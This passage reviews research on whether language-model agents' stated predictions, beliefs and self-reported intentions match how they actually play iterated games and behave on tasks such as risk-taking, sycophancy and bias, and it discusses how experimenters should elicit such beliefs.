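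An opponent that never changes is easy to predict, since repeating its last move in the transcript is enough, and this makes the failure to respond well more striking. Even when the researchers told Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move, its regret was 0.24, almost three times that of a simple learning program that wasn't told the move. Rock-paper-scissors is better evidence of this failure than the prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers also used. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a partner that always makes the same choice is to defect, so a generous agent would score badly however well it understood its partner.

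Relying on a model's stated predictions can also lead an experimenter to underestimate how well it plays. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a regret of only 0.07 in rock-paper-scissors, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly just 64% of the time when asked.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model played against a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the agent's previous move. The model predicted 89% of the partner's moves, but its regret was 4.79 points a round, compared with 0.25 for the learning program. To play well against such a partner, an agent has to predict the next move and also understand that defecting now will make the partner defect later. Experimenters should therefore ask the agent what the partner would do after each of the agent's possible moves.

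Later work supports the idea that this kind of belief matters most for cooperation. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model playing against tit-for-tat misidentified its opponent at the end of almost half of the rounds. When it identified the opponent correctly, it learned to reciprocate. Identifying the opponent mattered less when defecting was the best response, because the model already tended to defect when unsure. A low cooperation rate in such a model may therefore reflect uncertainty about its opponent.

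*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could complete tasks that depended on what other agents knew, and whether they could answer direct questions about that knowledge. The agents worked in a simulated household, where they had private information and could send only a limited number of messages. For example, one agent might have to make sure that another agent in a different room knew where a bowl was. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, but they correctly answered an average of 45% of direct questions about each other's knowledge.

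These two figures use different standards. Gemini Pro offers a fairer comparison. On the hard tasks, it completed 6.7% of individual attempts and answered 63.3% of the questions correctly. On the standard tasks, it completed 39.2% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The researchers had generated the hard set mainly from examples that models had failed to complete, which may explain much of the gap on the hard tasks. The study is better evidence that the two abilities can differ within a model than that models generally know more than they can use.

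*DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction to dialogue by asking models to forecast how a conversation will develop, though this is still closer to predicting than to choosing an action.

### Does asking about beliefs change cooperation?

Asking for a prediction before each move changed GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes. Riemer and colleagues found a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. When Llama 3 70B had to predict its partner's move before choosing, its regret fell from 1.00 to 0.55 points a round, and Mixtral's fell from 2.37 to 1.57. Each partner made the same choice every round, so lower regret meant more defection. An experimenter who asked for predictions this way would therefore record less cooperation.

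Agents don't always act on the beliefs they state. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), models chose the best action more often if they first stated what the opponent would do. GPT-4's stated beliefs were over 95% accurate, but it still chose the best action only about 70% of the time. It sometimes overlooked the belief or revised it while choosing.

Klingborg and colleagues found that asking models to say publicly what others should do also affected cooperation. When the prompt mentioned conformity and self-consistency, the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma if they only had to act, but cooperated inconsistently if they also had to state this belief. The researchers suggest that the statement gave the models another way to conform. The statement was a public opinion about what is right, so the result doesn't show how a private question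 about the partner would affect cooperation.

In a public-goods game, Teo (2026) told agents how much the other players contributed on average, instead of asking them what they expected, and recorded how much they gave in response (*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*). Each of the four players had 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed paid 0.4 to every player. For each extra token from the others, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, similar to people who cooperate conditionally. The smallest model in this test gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more.

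Teo calls this a best response, but a player always loses a net 0.6 for each token contributed, so giving nothing earns the most. The slope therefore measures a taste for reciprocity. Because every agent receives the same expectation, the method helps separate preferences from beliefs.

Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average. Teo concludes that the agents did not update their beliefs about each other, but agents that update perfectly can also keep giving the same amount. For example, if each agent gives 5 tokens plus half of what it expects the others to give on average, four agents that start at 10 will stay at 10 because their expectations turn out to be right. To test Teo's conclusion, an experimenter would have to ask copies of the agents each round what they expected the others to give.

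### Personality scores and specific intentions

Experimenters sometimes try to predict cooperation or other behaviour from what a model says about itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness. The models then did tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction seen in people, where chance would give 50%. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no clear effect on its sycophancy.

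This is good evidence against interpreting a model's trait scores the way one would interpret a person's. It is weaker evidence that the scores contain no information, because 24% is well above the 5% of links expected to be significant by chance at the usual threshold.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, argues that broad traits were the wrong test because they predict specific acts poorly even in people. The researchers asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three tasks, similar to results for people. The best correlations for Big Five traits were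 0.06 to 0.07.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average of 0.40 leaves out implicit bias, where models that reported a stronger intention to be fair gave more stereotyped answers. Including it lowers the average to 0.25.

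The sycophancy result suggests that the questions influenced behaviour. The models' self-reports were fairly similar whether the task came in the same conversation or a separate one (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in the two conditions was uncorrelated (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a way of behaving tended to adopt it. Self-reports clearly predicted behaviour across separate conversations for only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. Personas made the models' self-reports more stable but did not make their behaviour match those reports.

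So a question about a specific act is better than a personality test, but a good correlation within one conversation may partly reflect the effect of asking. An experimenter can avoid that effect by privately asking a copy of Ada instead. The separate conversations that Kocielnik and colleagues used shared only settings and instructions, whereas the copy has the whole game in its context, so its answer may predict Ada's next choice better than their results suggest. The experimenter can check this by asking the copy whether it will hunt the stag and comparing its answer with what Ada does.
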